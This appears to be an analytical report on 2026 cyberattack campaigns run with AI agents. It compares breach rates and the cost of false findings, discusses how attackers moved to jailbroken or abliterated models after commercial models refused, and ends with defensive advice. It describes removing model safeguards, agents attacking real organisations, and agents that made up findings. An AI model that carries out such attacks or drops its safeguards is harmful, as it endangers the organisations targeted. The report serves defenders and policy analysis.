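An attacker's reach has at least four parts: how many targets he examines, what share of them he breaches, how far he gets into each one, and how much of his own time each one takes. Acronis's count of hundreds of organisations in the BOSSAI case measures only the number of targets.

The number of breaches is the number of targets multiplied by the share breached. The attacker's time limits how many targets he can handle. If each one needs half an hour of his attention and he works 40 hours a week, he can handle 80 targets a week, no matter how many agents he runs. Once he reaches that limit, agents that only scan faster don't help him.

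### The BabidiGhost campaign

BabidiGhost probably had the most break-ins of any known 2026 campaign that investigators attribute to one person. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) describes an AI agent that took over 1,093 servers in four weeks. The servers ran Metabase, a program that companies use to view their own databases. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) reports that the agent targeted 19,979 Metabase servers, which puts its success rate at 5.5%. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model, and the recorded bill for the model was about US$27, or about 2.5 cents per captured server.

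SOCRadar thinks the operator is a French speaker of low to moderate skill who wanted money. Over nine days in November he typed 1,801 orders in plain language, and the agent went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) reports that the agent stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls, even though the operator couldn't find his own output files. SOCRadar examined 14 of the targets in depth. The agent breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and only scouted the other five.

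The agent made up results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only the damage it could support with evidence. But as with BOSSAI, the figures come from one company's reading of the attacker's files.

Two other cases have fewer published details. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that an attacker got into the administration pages of 429 websites and took data from four organisations. In May 2026, the security company Trend Micro found the exposed files of a lone attacker who had cracked the passwords of 29 website administrators, broken into one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet.

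### The campaigns compared

A blank cell in the table means that nobody has published a usable figure.

| Campaign | Targets examined | Breached | Depth | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Hundreds, of which about 25 attacked | Six confirmed | Mostly one database or set of records per victim | Read and copied reports, hours unknown |
| BabidiGhost, Metabase servers | 19,979 | 1,093 (5.5%) | Full rights over the Metabase program | About a minute per target at most |
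| BabidiGhost, nine days in November | Over 50 | Two of the 14 studied, three more partly | A customer database, 8.6 GB of town-hall files | At most 36 orders per target |
| FortiGate | | Over 600 devices | Firewalls, plus all Windows credentials at several organisations | |
| Mexican government | At least nine bodies | Nine, of which three dispute it | 305 servers at the tax authority | About 121 prompts per body |
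| knaithe | Over 460 | 14 (3%) | Data from three organisations, commands run on 11 servers | |
| Operation Snowball | 14 organisations | One, probably two | Several internal networks | Short messages, total unknown |
| Internet provider | One company | One | Subscriber records, at least four servers | |
| CyberXero | | 429 administration pages | Over 628,000 records from four organisations | |
| Trend Micro's lone attacker | | 29 administrator accounts, one company | One wallet emptied | |
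| Taiwan's government (a group) | 21 systems mapped | 85 accounts | Over 2,500 staff records | |

The blanks in the "targets examined" column matter most, because the success rate can't be calculated without those figures. AWS reports how many firewalls the FortiGate attacker entered but not how many they tried. Entering 600 would be alarming if they had tried 1,000, but if they had tried a million, it would mean that nearly all the firewalls had passwords the attacker couldn't guess.

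The human effort figures are averages. The attacker in Mexico typed 1,088 prompts for nine victims, and BabidiGhost's operator typed 1,801 orders for at least 50 targets. He can't have thought much about individual Metabase servers, because even if he had spent 12 hours a day on them for four weeks, he would have had one minute for each.

Getting deep into a victim's systems therefore still seems to take human attention. The Mexican campaign took more than three times as many prompts per target as BabidiGhost's nine days in November, and it went much further into the victims' networks. Operation Snowball is the exception, because its operator typed very little and the agent still moved through several internal networks. But that agent spent more than two weeks on one provider and the organisations it hosted, so the operator got deep access with little effort but attacked a narrower range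 of targets.

There is no clear sign of growth over time either. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal using Claude Code for extortion had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. A year later, BOSSAI's agents attacked about 25 organisations and breached six. Counting something other than organisations can make a campaign look much bigger. For example, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a very fast theft, but one badly protected database can hold thousands of passwords.

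### The success rate in Thailand

Only the Thai part of the BOSSAI campaign has a published count at each stage. The operator's list covered 45 institutions. The agents confirmed weaknesses at five of them, or 11%, and took data from three, or 7%.

With numbers this small, one more or one fewer theft would have changed the final rate by about two percentage points. The rate also depends on what counts as a target. Three thefts from 489 listed connection points and subsystems is 0.6%, but if the agents properly tested only 20 of the institutions, which is possible, the rate would be 15%. The breach rate for the whole campaign varies in the same way. Six breaches are 24% of the roughly 25 organisations the agents attacked, but at most 3% of the total if "hundreds" means at least 200.

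The Thai rate of 7% and BabidiGhost's 5.5% measure different things. BOSSAI's operator chose universities that seemed likely to have weaknesses and looked for any way in, while BabidiGhost's agent used the same few known flaws on thousands of copies of one program. In both cases the attackers filtered their targets first, so a typical organisation's chance of a breach should be lower than either figure.

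It's also unclear how much of the 7% is due to AI. A person with an ordinary scanner might have found the same SQL injection weaknesses at the same five universities, but more slowly. Somebody would have to test the same 45 institutions with and without AI to find out.

### What false findings cost

More than half of the serious findings from one of BOSSAI's tools were false. Suppose an operator's agents report 200 serious findings with the same error rate, and he spends 15 minutes checking each. The checking would take 50 hours, and he would waste more than 25 of them on false findings.

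He then spends 30 minutes checking for each real weakness he finds, instead of 15. In general, if *f* is the share of findings that are false, he spends 15/(1 − *f*) minutes per real one. If 80% are false, that is 75 minutes.

Running twice as many scanning agents would give this operator 400 findings and 100 hours of checking. He would do better with an agent that could throw out half of the false findings from his current scans without losing any real ones. That would leave 150 findings, which would take 37.5 hours to check.

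An attacker can also skip the checking and let the agents try everything. A professional tester who reported 100 nonexistent weaknesses would soon lose the client, but an attacker loses only computing time and perhaps the element of surprise. This approach works best when a program can check automatically whether an attack has succeeded, for example by testing whether a login opens the administrator's page. That helps explain why the biggest totals in the table come from simple methods repeated on thousands of similar machines. At a university or a fire department, where every system is different, a person still has to work out whether the agent has found anything.

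### Attackers without AI agents

The closest comparison with BOSSAI is another Taiwanese case involving ambulance data. Prosecutors in Kaohsiung have indicted a 30-year-old former ambulance worker for hacking into emergency dispatch systems and selling the data to four funeral companies. The Taipei Times reports that the operation lasted four years and that he confessed, but it doesn't mention AI.

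According to the investigators, funeral companies hired him in 2021 to study the interior ministry's dispatch system, and he started hacking it in 2022. He began with a demonstration server and eventually obtained live incident data, including locations and call times, from 21 of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties. The ministry and Kaohsiung's fire department published less data and tightened their controls, but the leaks continued. The companies gained five to ten clients a month. He earned between several thousand and tens of thousands of Taiwan dollars a month, which is probably no more than about US$3,000.

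The investigators counted more than 30 million unauthorised connections a year, or nearly one per second. He must have used programs to make that many, but a simple script that checked for new incidents every second would have been enough. He covered almost the whole country, while the dispatch records that Acronis saw BOSSAI's agents take came from seven districts of Taipei.

He did have some advantages. He knew the emergency services from the inside and had months to study one system. Prosecutors also suspect that the funeral companies' own IT engineers were involved, so he may not have worked entirely alone. Nothing suggests that he could also have broken into a Thai university.

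Two American cases show how much a skilled attacker can do with ordinary programs. In 2019 a former Amazon engineer stole data on more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One. According to the US Justice Department, she had built a tool that scanned Amazon cloud accounts for faulty settings, and she used it to take data from more than 30 organisations. A jury convicted her in 2022. In 2024 hackers used stolen passwords to get into companies' accounts at Snowflake, another cloud business. In an indictment that year, US prosecutors accused two men of breaching at least ten organisations and extorting about US$2.5 million from at least three of them.

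BOSSAI's operator breached six organisations, fewer than the Capital One intruder or the Snowflake hackers, but the targets were more varied. The Capital One intruder looked for one kind of mistake on one company's cloud, and the Snowflake hackers attacked customers of one service. BOSSAI's operator targeted dispatch systems, a lender and foreign universities within a few months. A person has to read manuals and write new scripts for each new kind of system. An agent can do at least a rough version of that work in minutes, which may be the most useful thing it adds.

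### Breadth, skill and cost

Acronis told Lagonsin that AI "doesn't necessarily make an attacker more sophisticated", but can greatly increase one person's reach. The break-ins support this. BOSSAI's agents got in through default passwords and SQL injection, the FortiGate attacker gave up on well-kept networks, and SOCRadar found no previously unknown flaws in BabidiGhost's campaign. BabidiGhost's agent also wrote 11 scripts to guess its way past two-step logins, and all of them failed. Trend Micro similarly concludes from the lone attacker it studied that AI expands an operation without guaranteeing large-scale success.

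Acronis could mean the operator's skill or the campaign's. BabidiGhost's operator apparently learned little about hacking, but his agent wrote working scanners and attack code for him. Without it he would probably have breached nobody. His campaign was about as skilled as a competent criminal's, even if he himself was less skilled. With the models these attackers used, agents seem to have helped beginners a great deal, but there is much less evidence that they let experts do more than they already could.

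Dream, the company that reported the July attack on Taiwan's government, argues that the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed while the cost of defence has not, according to CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers*. BabidiGhost's US$27 bill is strong evidence for this. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that attackers no longer have to decide whether a small organisation such as a community college is worth an afternoon's work, because that work now costs them almost nothing.

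Suppose, using invented numbers, that a college's data would bring an attacker US$500 and he has a one in 20 chance of getting in. The attempt is then worth US$25 to him on average. A skilled person would want more than that for an afternoon's work, so the college is safe. If an agent can make the attempt for a few cents, it becomes worthwhile to attack the college and thousands of others like it.

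However, the model bill doesn't cover everything an attack requires. BabidiGhost's operator ran his agent on a hijacked server, so somebody else paid for the machine. Dream itself says that a system like the one used in Taiwan takes careful adjustment, and in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry describes a "hybrid approach" that combined agents with conventional operations. Models can also be expensive. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, the threat-intelligence blogger BushidoToken (2026) cites SOCRadar's findings that two ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks using a gang's software, spent about US$4,500 and US$23,900 on models. Those sums are still small next to a seven-figure ransom, so "collapsed" may be a fair description of this part of the cost.

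A more sceptical view is that ordinary automation explains most of what these attackers achieved. The Kaohsiung and Capital One cases are strong evidence for this, and so is knaithe's campaign. That campaign comes closest to comparing the same person with and without an agent, although the targets differed and AI may have helped write the scripts behind all 14 breaches. Even in the attack on Taiwan's government, some of the work was fairly routine. The agents used an existing text-recognition program to solve the distorted-text puzzles on login pages, then tried predictable passwords. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told CPO Magazine that the agents had relied on known kinds of weakness.

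BushidoToken adds that leading ransomware groups mostly don't use agent frameworks. Their affiliates usually buy access to a company's network from other criminals, so they don't need an agent to find a way in. Once inside, they have tools that work, and an agent's mistake could set off an alarm and lose them the ransom. BushidoToken also thinks the models cost too much, which is less convincing given the sums above. If leading ransomware groups see little use for agents, agents probably don't multiply a skilled person's results by ten.

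The sceptics have the better explanation for the largest totals. Once someone has a script that breaks into one Metabase server or firewall, the script can try the other 20,000 without AI. But that doesn't explain how a man who couldn't find his own files got a working script, or how the attacker in Mexico had a failing one rewritten eight times in seven minutes. A skilled person could already breach dozens of similar systems before agents existed. The apparent changes in 2026 are that an unskilled person can do it too, and that one person can work on many different kinds of system at once. The evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate of how much agents extend anyone's reach.

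### Careless attackers are easier to study

BOSSAI, FortiGate, Operation Snowball, BabidiGhost, knaithe and Trend Micro's lone attacker each became known because somebody left a server open, so the table mostly leaves out attackers who secure their servers. An open server also exposed the ransomware affiliates in The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), who targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

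This selection effect can badly distort a success rate. Suppose 100 attackers use agents, half of them careless and half careful. The careless ones breach 5% of their targets and the careful ones 20%, so the true average is 12.5%. If researchers find open servers belonging to 25 of the careless attackers and only one of the careful ones, the average among those 26 is 5.6%, less than half the true figure. These numbers are invented, but the measured rate will be too low whenever careful attackers are also better at breaking in, which seems likely.

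The sample therefore probably understates the skill of attackers who use agents and the reliability of those agents. This could partly explain Acronis's conclusion that AI adds breadth without sophistication, because researchers have mostly read the files of attackers who weren't very sophisticated to begin with. The attack on the internet provider fits this suspicion, though it is only one case. Microsoft seems to have investigated it from the victim's side, and that attacker recovered from failures far better than the one in the FortiGate campaign.

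The same problem weakens BushidoToken's evidence about ransomware gangs, as BushidoToken partly admits. A gang could use a model on its own machines to write scripts or sort stolen documents, and investigators would see almost no sign of it unless the gang made a mistake. There are few reports of AI in major ransomware attacks, which may mean that the gangs rarely use it or that they use it carefully.

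The bias probably goes the other way for the number of targets, and the typical attacker with agents may well examine far fewer than BOSSAI's operator did. A campaign against hundreds of organisations needs more machines and runs for longer than an attack on one company, so researchers have more chances to find it by chance. Security companies also have more reason to report a campaign in 11 countries than one that failed.

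Evidence from open servers can also overstate the part that AI played. An agent leaves long conversations and reports behind, while a person who thinks of an idea and types one command leaves a single line. In knaithe's case the agent exposed the server, so using agents may make an attacker more likely to end up in the sample.

Companies that run commercial models can see both careful and careless customers. But Anthropic can monitor Claude use only through accounts it can see, and BOSSAI's operator used models on his own machines for most of his attacking.

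## Did the refusals of AI models slow the attacker down?

Refusals probably slowed BOSSAI's operator down, because they led him to switch from strong commercial models to weaker ones that made more mistakes. Nobody can say by how much, since he never ran the same campaign with a strong model that didn't refuse.

### What the models refused

According to Acronis, commercial models were willing to "aid and abet" the operator but resisted every prompt for an attack. Their makers can't easily train them to refuse earlier steps, such as setting up a rented server. That request looks the same whoever makes it, and a model that refused such work would be of little use to ordinary programmers.

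Commercial models may sometimes have helped him attack. The Hacker News says only that they "mostly refused", and a model that resists a prompt can still do part of the work.

Several commercial models repeatedly asked the operator to prove that his requests were legal, and refused when he didn't. A real penetration tester could show a letter of permission from the client. Acronis points out that nobody knows how the models would have reacted to a forged letter. A model can't phone the client, so asking for proof is a weak check unless somebody verifies it.

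A model's maker can check its customers instead. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe how the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself, only to trusted defenders in April. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

The refusals of the Chinese open models, which according to Acronis even included lectures to the operator on cyber laws, are more surprising because other testers have found Chinese models very compliant. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64%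 to 100% of simulated tests, with simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to publish such a comparison. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a similar experience. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that refusals barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

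These findings don't necessarily contradict Acronis. The operator may have used other Chinese models, and the same model can accept one request and refuse another. Asking a model to carry out an exercise on a test network is also different from asking it to attack a real organisation. GLM-5.3 refused at least one person who asked it to attack a real target.

Commercial models have also been inconsistent in refusing attackers. Claude's refusals only briefly delayed the attacker who breached Mexican government bodies. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already reported a large spying campaign in 2025 in which AI did almost all the work. The makers may have strengthened their safeguards by the time BOSSAI's operator tried their models. Or he may have given up sooner than the attacker in the Mexican case because he had an alternative that didn't refuse his requests.

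### What the switch cost

Acronis describes the abliterated models as less effective. They also had limited computing resources, because the operator had to fit them into the memory of his own graphics processors.

For example, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than most consumer graphics cards hold. People often compress such a model to about a quarter of that size, which reduces its quality somewhat. Several agents can share the compressed model, but then they compete for the same processor. With only a few processors, BOSSAI's operator had to choose between a better model and more agents working at once.

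The weaker models also slowed him down, since he had to read about security flaws they had made up. Commercial models would probably have made up fewer, but he would still have had to copy reports between agents.

It's harder to tell why the abliterated models were weaker. They may have been too small to do the work well even without the alteration, or the alteration may have damaged them. Finding out would require giving the same job to a model before and after the alteration.

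### Tracebit's trial

Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (September 2026) comes close to that test. The security company ran 82 attacks using the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and abliterated builds of it by an outside developer. The attacks took place on Amazon's cloud in a cyber range, a practice network built for hacking. The attacking agent's goal was to get administrator rights, which give control of the whole cloud account.

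| | Original model | Abliterated builds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached administrator rights | 20.5% | 2.3% |
| Runs, as the percentages imply | 8 of 39 | 1 of 43 |
| Time to the first critical action | 13.5 minutes | 28.4 and 29.9 minutes |

Tracebit sums this up as a ninefold difference. The trial suggests that the difference is real, because a gap this wide would appear by chance in only about 1% of such trials if both versions were equally good. But the size of the difference is much less certain, because the abliterated builds succeeded only once. If they had had two successes instead of one, the difference would have been a little over fourfold.

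The cause is also uncertain, and Tracebit says it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone. Besides changing the weights, the developer added built-in instructions for the model to obey its operator and leave out warnings. Those instructions might have made the agent worse at planning, or the gap could come from another difference between the setups.

Tracebit sells decoys, which are fake files and passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Its article also promotes a text that made both versions of the model stop when planted in decoys, so that claim deserves more caution than the success rates. The finding that abliterated models attack badly makes the threat look smaller, which doesn't obviously help Tracebit sell security products. Still, Tracebit designed the test environment and chose the model, and another team might find a different gap between the two versions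 with a different network.

The original model reached administrator rights in about a fifth of its runs, so its safety training can't have been much of an obstacle in this environment. By switching to the abliterated build, an attacker would have removed refusals that weren't stopping him and lost most of his successes. The models BOSSAI's operator tried first, however, did refuse.

Even a success rate of 2.3% can be useful to someone whose agents work unattended. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 30 tries with the abliterated builds for a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with three with the original. The extra 27 tries only take more time in a practice network, but in a company's network each would give the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

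### A hundred agents against one person

Larger abliterated models can do more. *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 100 agents spent five hours trying to get into Shankar's own online accounts. The agents used three freely available abliterated models running on rented processors. One was derived from GLM-5.3, one from a smaller version of GLM-5.3, and one from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Shankar had first tried the unaltered GLM-5.3, which refused.

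The agents got into five accounts. They got into three through weaknesses in old hobby projects that Shankar had built, and into the other two by guessing passwords. They didn't get into the most important accounts, which were email, the password manager and the bank. They also tried 16 times to trick people into helping them and collected some sensitive personal information.

Roughly 500 hours of agent work yielded five minor accounts. The agents' reliability was no better than BOSSAI's. They claimed to have found six software weaknesses, but three had no real effect or weren't convincing. They also set off more than a dozen password-reset emails that would have warned most victims.

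On the other hand, the agents started with little more than a name. They worked out which websites Shankar had built, tested nearly all of them and found real weaknesses within hours. A person could have done the same, but probably wouldn't have bothered with the forgotten demos of somebody who wasn't rich or famous. This fits the other evidence that agents mainly let an attacker go after more targets.

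The experiment had one target, and an unusual one, since most people don't run hobby websites with their own login systems. Shankar also kept the instructions simple to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, and thinks more effort would have improved the results substantially. The unaltered model refused, so there is no comparison like Tracebit's to show whether abliteration weakened these larger models.

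Shankar noticed that even the abliterated agents were rather cautious and passive by default. Tracebit warns that abliteration isn't guaranteed to remove every refusal. The BOSSAI agent that dropped the Honduran military system may therefore have kept some of the original model's caution.

### How long will the delay last?

A refusal holds an attacker back only while the models that don't refuse are clearly worse. Three analyses have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones, whose makers keep the model files private. AISI compared them on hacking tasks in July. The research group Epoch AI compared them in October using an index of hacking ability, presented in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the gap in general ability.

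| Source | What it measured | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability narrowed over the following year. The October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI used a different measure. In AISI's own tests, open models did relatively well on short tasks but fell further behind in long attacks, where an agent has to keep to a plan over dozens of steps. AISI calls the evidence from the long attacks weaker, though, because it ran them on only a few simulated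 networks.

The closed models are improving quickly as well. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a December test on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

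AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off, so an ordinary customer shouldn't expect the same help. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the test shows that safeguards matter more now, because a refusal by GPT-6.2 Astra may deny an attacker the ability to take over a well-protected network, while earlier models could barely attack a weak one.

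If open models stay six or seven months behind, one with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would appear around the middle of 2027. This is a rough projection, and AISI warned in July that its results don't predict whether open models will match the big jumps closed models had made since April. Such an open model could also appear sooner if the smaller gap in general ability carries over to hacking.

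Someone then has to alter the new model, but this probably won't take long. Shankar was already using altered versions of GLM-5.3 by 8 September, before American government testers published their assessment of the original on 17 September.

GLM-5.3 is strong enough to make the refusals of commercial models matter less. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used it to attack Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. If BOSSAI's operator had been able to run a model like this at full strength, he would have lost much less by switching from commercial models.

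His hardware might have prevented that, but companies now rent out abliterated models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a service that offers modified versions of GLM-5.3 through a web browser. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the company brought out a cheaper version in October. A customer of such a service doesn't need graphics processors, but he has to trust a company that could keep records of what he asks and hand them to the police. BOSSAI's operator avoided that risk by running the models himself.

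Open models are often cheap, too. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse in those attacks, so its low price partly reflects lower quality, but an attacker who can tolerate many failures may still prefer it.

### The dispute over hosting abliterated models

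Most people who want an abliterated model don't have to make one. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The site's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, but people disagree about whether that ban covers a model that simply never refuses.

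Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, told Stokel-Walker that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine". Many of the tool's users may want nothing worse than a violent story. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes that users of ordinary models complain that the models refuse innocuous requests.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker's article appeared in November, Hugging Face still hosted other models with similar descriptions and hadn't answered questions about why it removed only that one. The same uploader also still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 without the reference to attacks in its name.

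The second version suggests policing descriptions won't achieve much, since both models start from the same original and an attacker can use either. A host that wanted to keep capable abliterated models from attackers would have to judge them by what they can do, which is more work and would also affect people with legitimate uses.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering the resulting models to everybody is different. The BOSSAI case gives his argument some support, because the operator used ready-made platforms for much of his system and evidently preferred downloading tools to building them. Without a ready-made abliterated model, he might have lost days or weeks, though he could probably have found one elsewhere.

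Defenders also have reason to want such models, because a company that wants to know if an attack would work on its systems has to reproduce it, and a commercial model may refuse to help. SC Media reports that a co-founder of Abliteration.ai wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. He has a service to sell, and SC Media also quotes a safety expert, Andrew Yoon, who likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The need is still real, and Anthropic meets part of it by giving strong models to trusted defenders, but a small fire department or a Thai university is unlikely to be among the first to get access.

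The case for open models in general is stronger than the case for abliterated ones. AISI notes that organisations can run open models privately, without sending data to the maker, and adapt them to specific tasks. The maker can't withdraw a model that an organisation depends on. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.ai's weak safeguards, say that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

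In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert had expected a leak to lead to more hacking, but as an acceleration of existing trends. After researchers disclosed a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert still largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. One reason is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

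That point is fair for exploits but applies less to a campaign like BOSSAI's. Agents can also carry out many of the other steps, and BOSSAI's break-ins relied on default passwords and SQL injection, which don't require a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Attackers of this kind needed nothing stronger than the models that were already open before the October flaws.

Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that nobody can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users any longer. This is true of every open model already released, because a host can delete its own copy but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It isn't yet true of abilities that only closed models have. Hosting rules could still slow the spread of altered versions of the next strong open model if the host acts in the first days after its release.

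## What should defenders change?

BOSSAI's agents got in through old, well-known weaknesses. The table lists the main ones, as The Hacker News describes them, with their standard remedies.

| Weakness | Where the agents found it | Standard remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data available without a login | Taipei's patient-care platform | Require a login, and check on every request that the user may see the record |
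| Default password | Dispatch-technology vendor | Change it before the system goes live, and keep the administration page off the public internet |
| Secret in public web code | Emergency management information system | Keep keys on the server, and replace any that visitors could have seen |
| SQL injection | Taiwanese lending firm and Thai universities | Send the database its command and the visitor's text separately |

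Programmers call the last remedy a parameterised query. A vulnerable search form joins its own command and the visitor's text into one string, with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the text separately, so the database treats the text only as a search term. The lending firm's programmers need to make this change at each of its 16 injection points.

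Until they finish, the firm can limit the damage by restricting what each form's database account may read. A page for searching courses, for example, doesn't need access to a table of administrators. If the Thai university that lost 2,563 rows had set such limits, the same flaw might have exposed something much less sensitive.

When a web page exposes a key, the owner has to create a new one and make everyone log in again. Deleting the key from the page still leaves copies in visitors' browsers and, in this case, probably among the attacker's files.

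Systems sometimes stay exposed because the people responsible for security don't monitor them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026) describes a Taiwanese agency that built a project system that didn't properly check users' permissions, so strangers could read, change or delete participants' information. The system ran on a separate network that the agency's security staff didn't monitor, and they learned of the flaw from outsiders. The ministry advises organisations to keep an inventory of their outside connections and monitor all of them. Taipei's patient-care platform may also have gone unmonitored, since it still held data from 2018, but nobody has publicly explained why it was exposed.

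Installing updates faster would probably not have prevented most of BOSSAI's breaches. Updates don't usually fix a missing password or a flawed form that the owner's own programmers wrote. The dispatch-technology vendor is a partial exception, because the agents tried to install a web shell there through a known software flaw. They failed, and the vendor may already have patched the flaw.

### Why old weaknesses are more dangerous now

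An organisation could once leave a weakness open for years without much risk, because attackers didn't have time to look everywhere. Suppose an attacker picks targets at random each month from 10,000 similar organisations (the numbers here are invented). If he can check ten a month, each organisation has about a 1% chance of being checked within a year. Without any change in its defences, that chance rises to 46% if agents let him check 500 a month, and to almost 100% if there are ten such attackers.

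Organisations therefore have less time to fix security flaws. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a 24 November advisory from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends installing critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. It also recommends putting fewer systems on the internet and protecting the rest with a second login step or passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device.

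Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs focuses more on choosing which flaws to fix first. In one notice, it cites a forecast of up to 66,000 vulnerabilities this year, or about 180 a day, and tells organisations to concentrate their limited staff on those that attackers are exploiting. In its March report, the ministry advises agencies to start with flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 for severity and appear on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Agencies can then rank these flaws by their estimated chance of being exploited within 30 days.

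A flaw goes on the American list only after someone has exploited it, which is too late for the first victims. Systems like exploit_agent, which write an attack from the update, make that delay more dangerous. An organisation could follow the Swiss deadline for the few systems that outsiders can reach and use the Taiwanese ranking for everything else.

### Detecting a fast, noisy attacker

Defenders may have little time to respond. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that in some intrusions with ARTEX, an open-source agent platform, attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The figure comes from outside research and describes the faster cases, so a typical attack may well take longer.

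If an attack that fast started at six on a Friday evening, staff who read the logs at nine on Monday morning would discover it 60 hours after the attacker gained privileged access. Hiring more staff wouldn't solve the problem, because there is too much to read. Taiwan's digital ministry collected 73,093 pieces of security intelligence from government agencies in March 2026, nearly half of them about scanning and other information gathering. One person spending a minute on each would need more than seven months of full-time work to read them all.

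Fast attacks are also easier to notice. Otto reports Google's finding that tools like exploit_agent sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. The FBI reaches a similar conclusion about ARTEX, whose agents in one case sent more than 500 requests guessing folder names on a website, which ordinary visitors don't do.

Italy's national incident-response team warns that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). But while one request for a student's record can be normal, 2,000 in an hour are not. The team therefore advises defenders to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen.

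A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can make in a given time, and it is one of the cheapest defences against this kind of traffic. If a system allows ten login attempts an hour per account, trying 10,000 likely passwords on one account takes almost six weeks. The former ambulance worker in Kaohsiung made nearly one unauthorised connection per second, far more than a dispatcher would need, so a strict limit might have greatly reduced what he could collect.

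Attackers can get around limits on login attempts by trying one common password on thousands of accounts, or by spreading their requests over many rented machines. An alert based on the total number of failed logins can catch both methods, because the total still rises. An attacker could slow his agents down until the total looks normal, but he would then reach far fewer targets.

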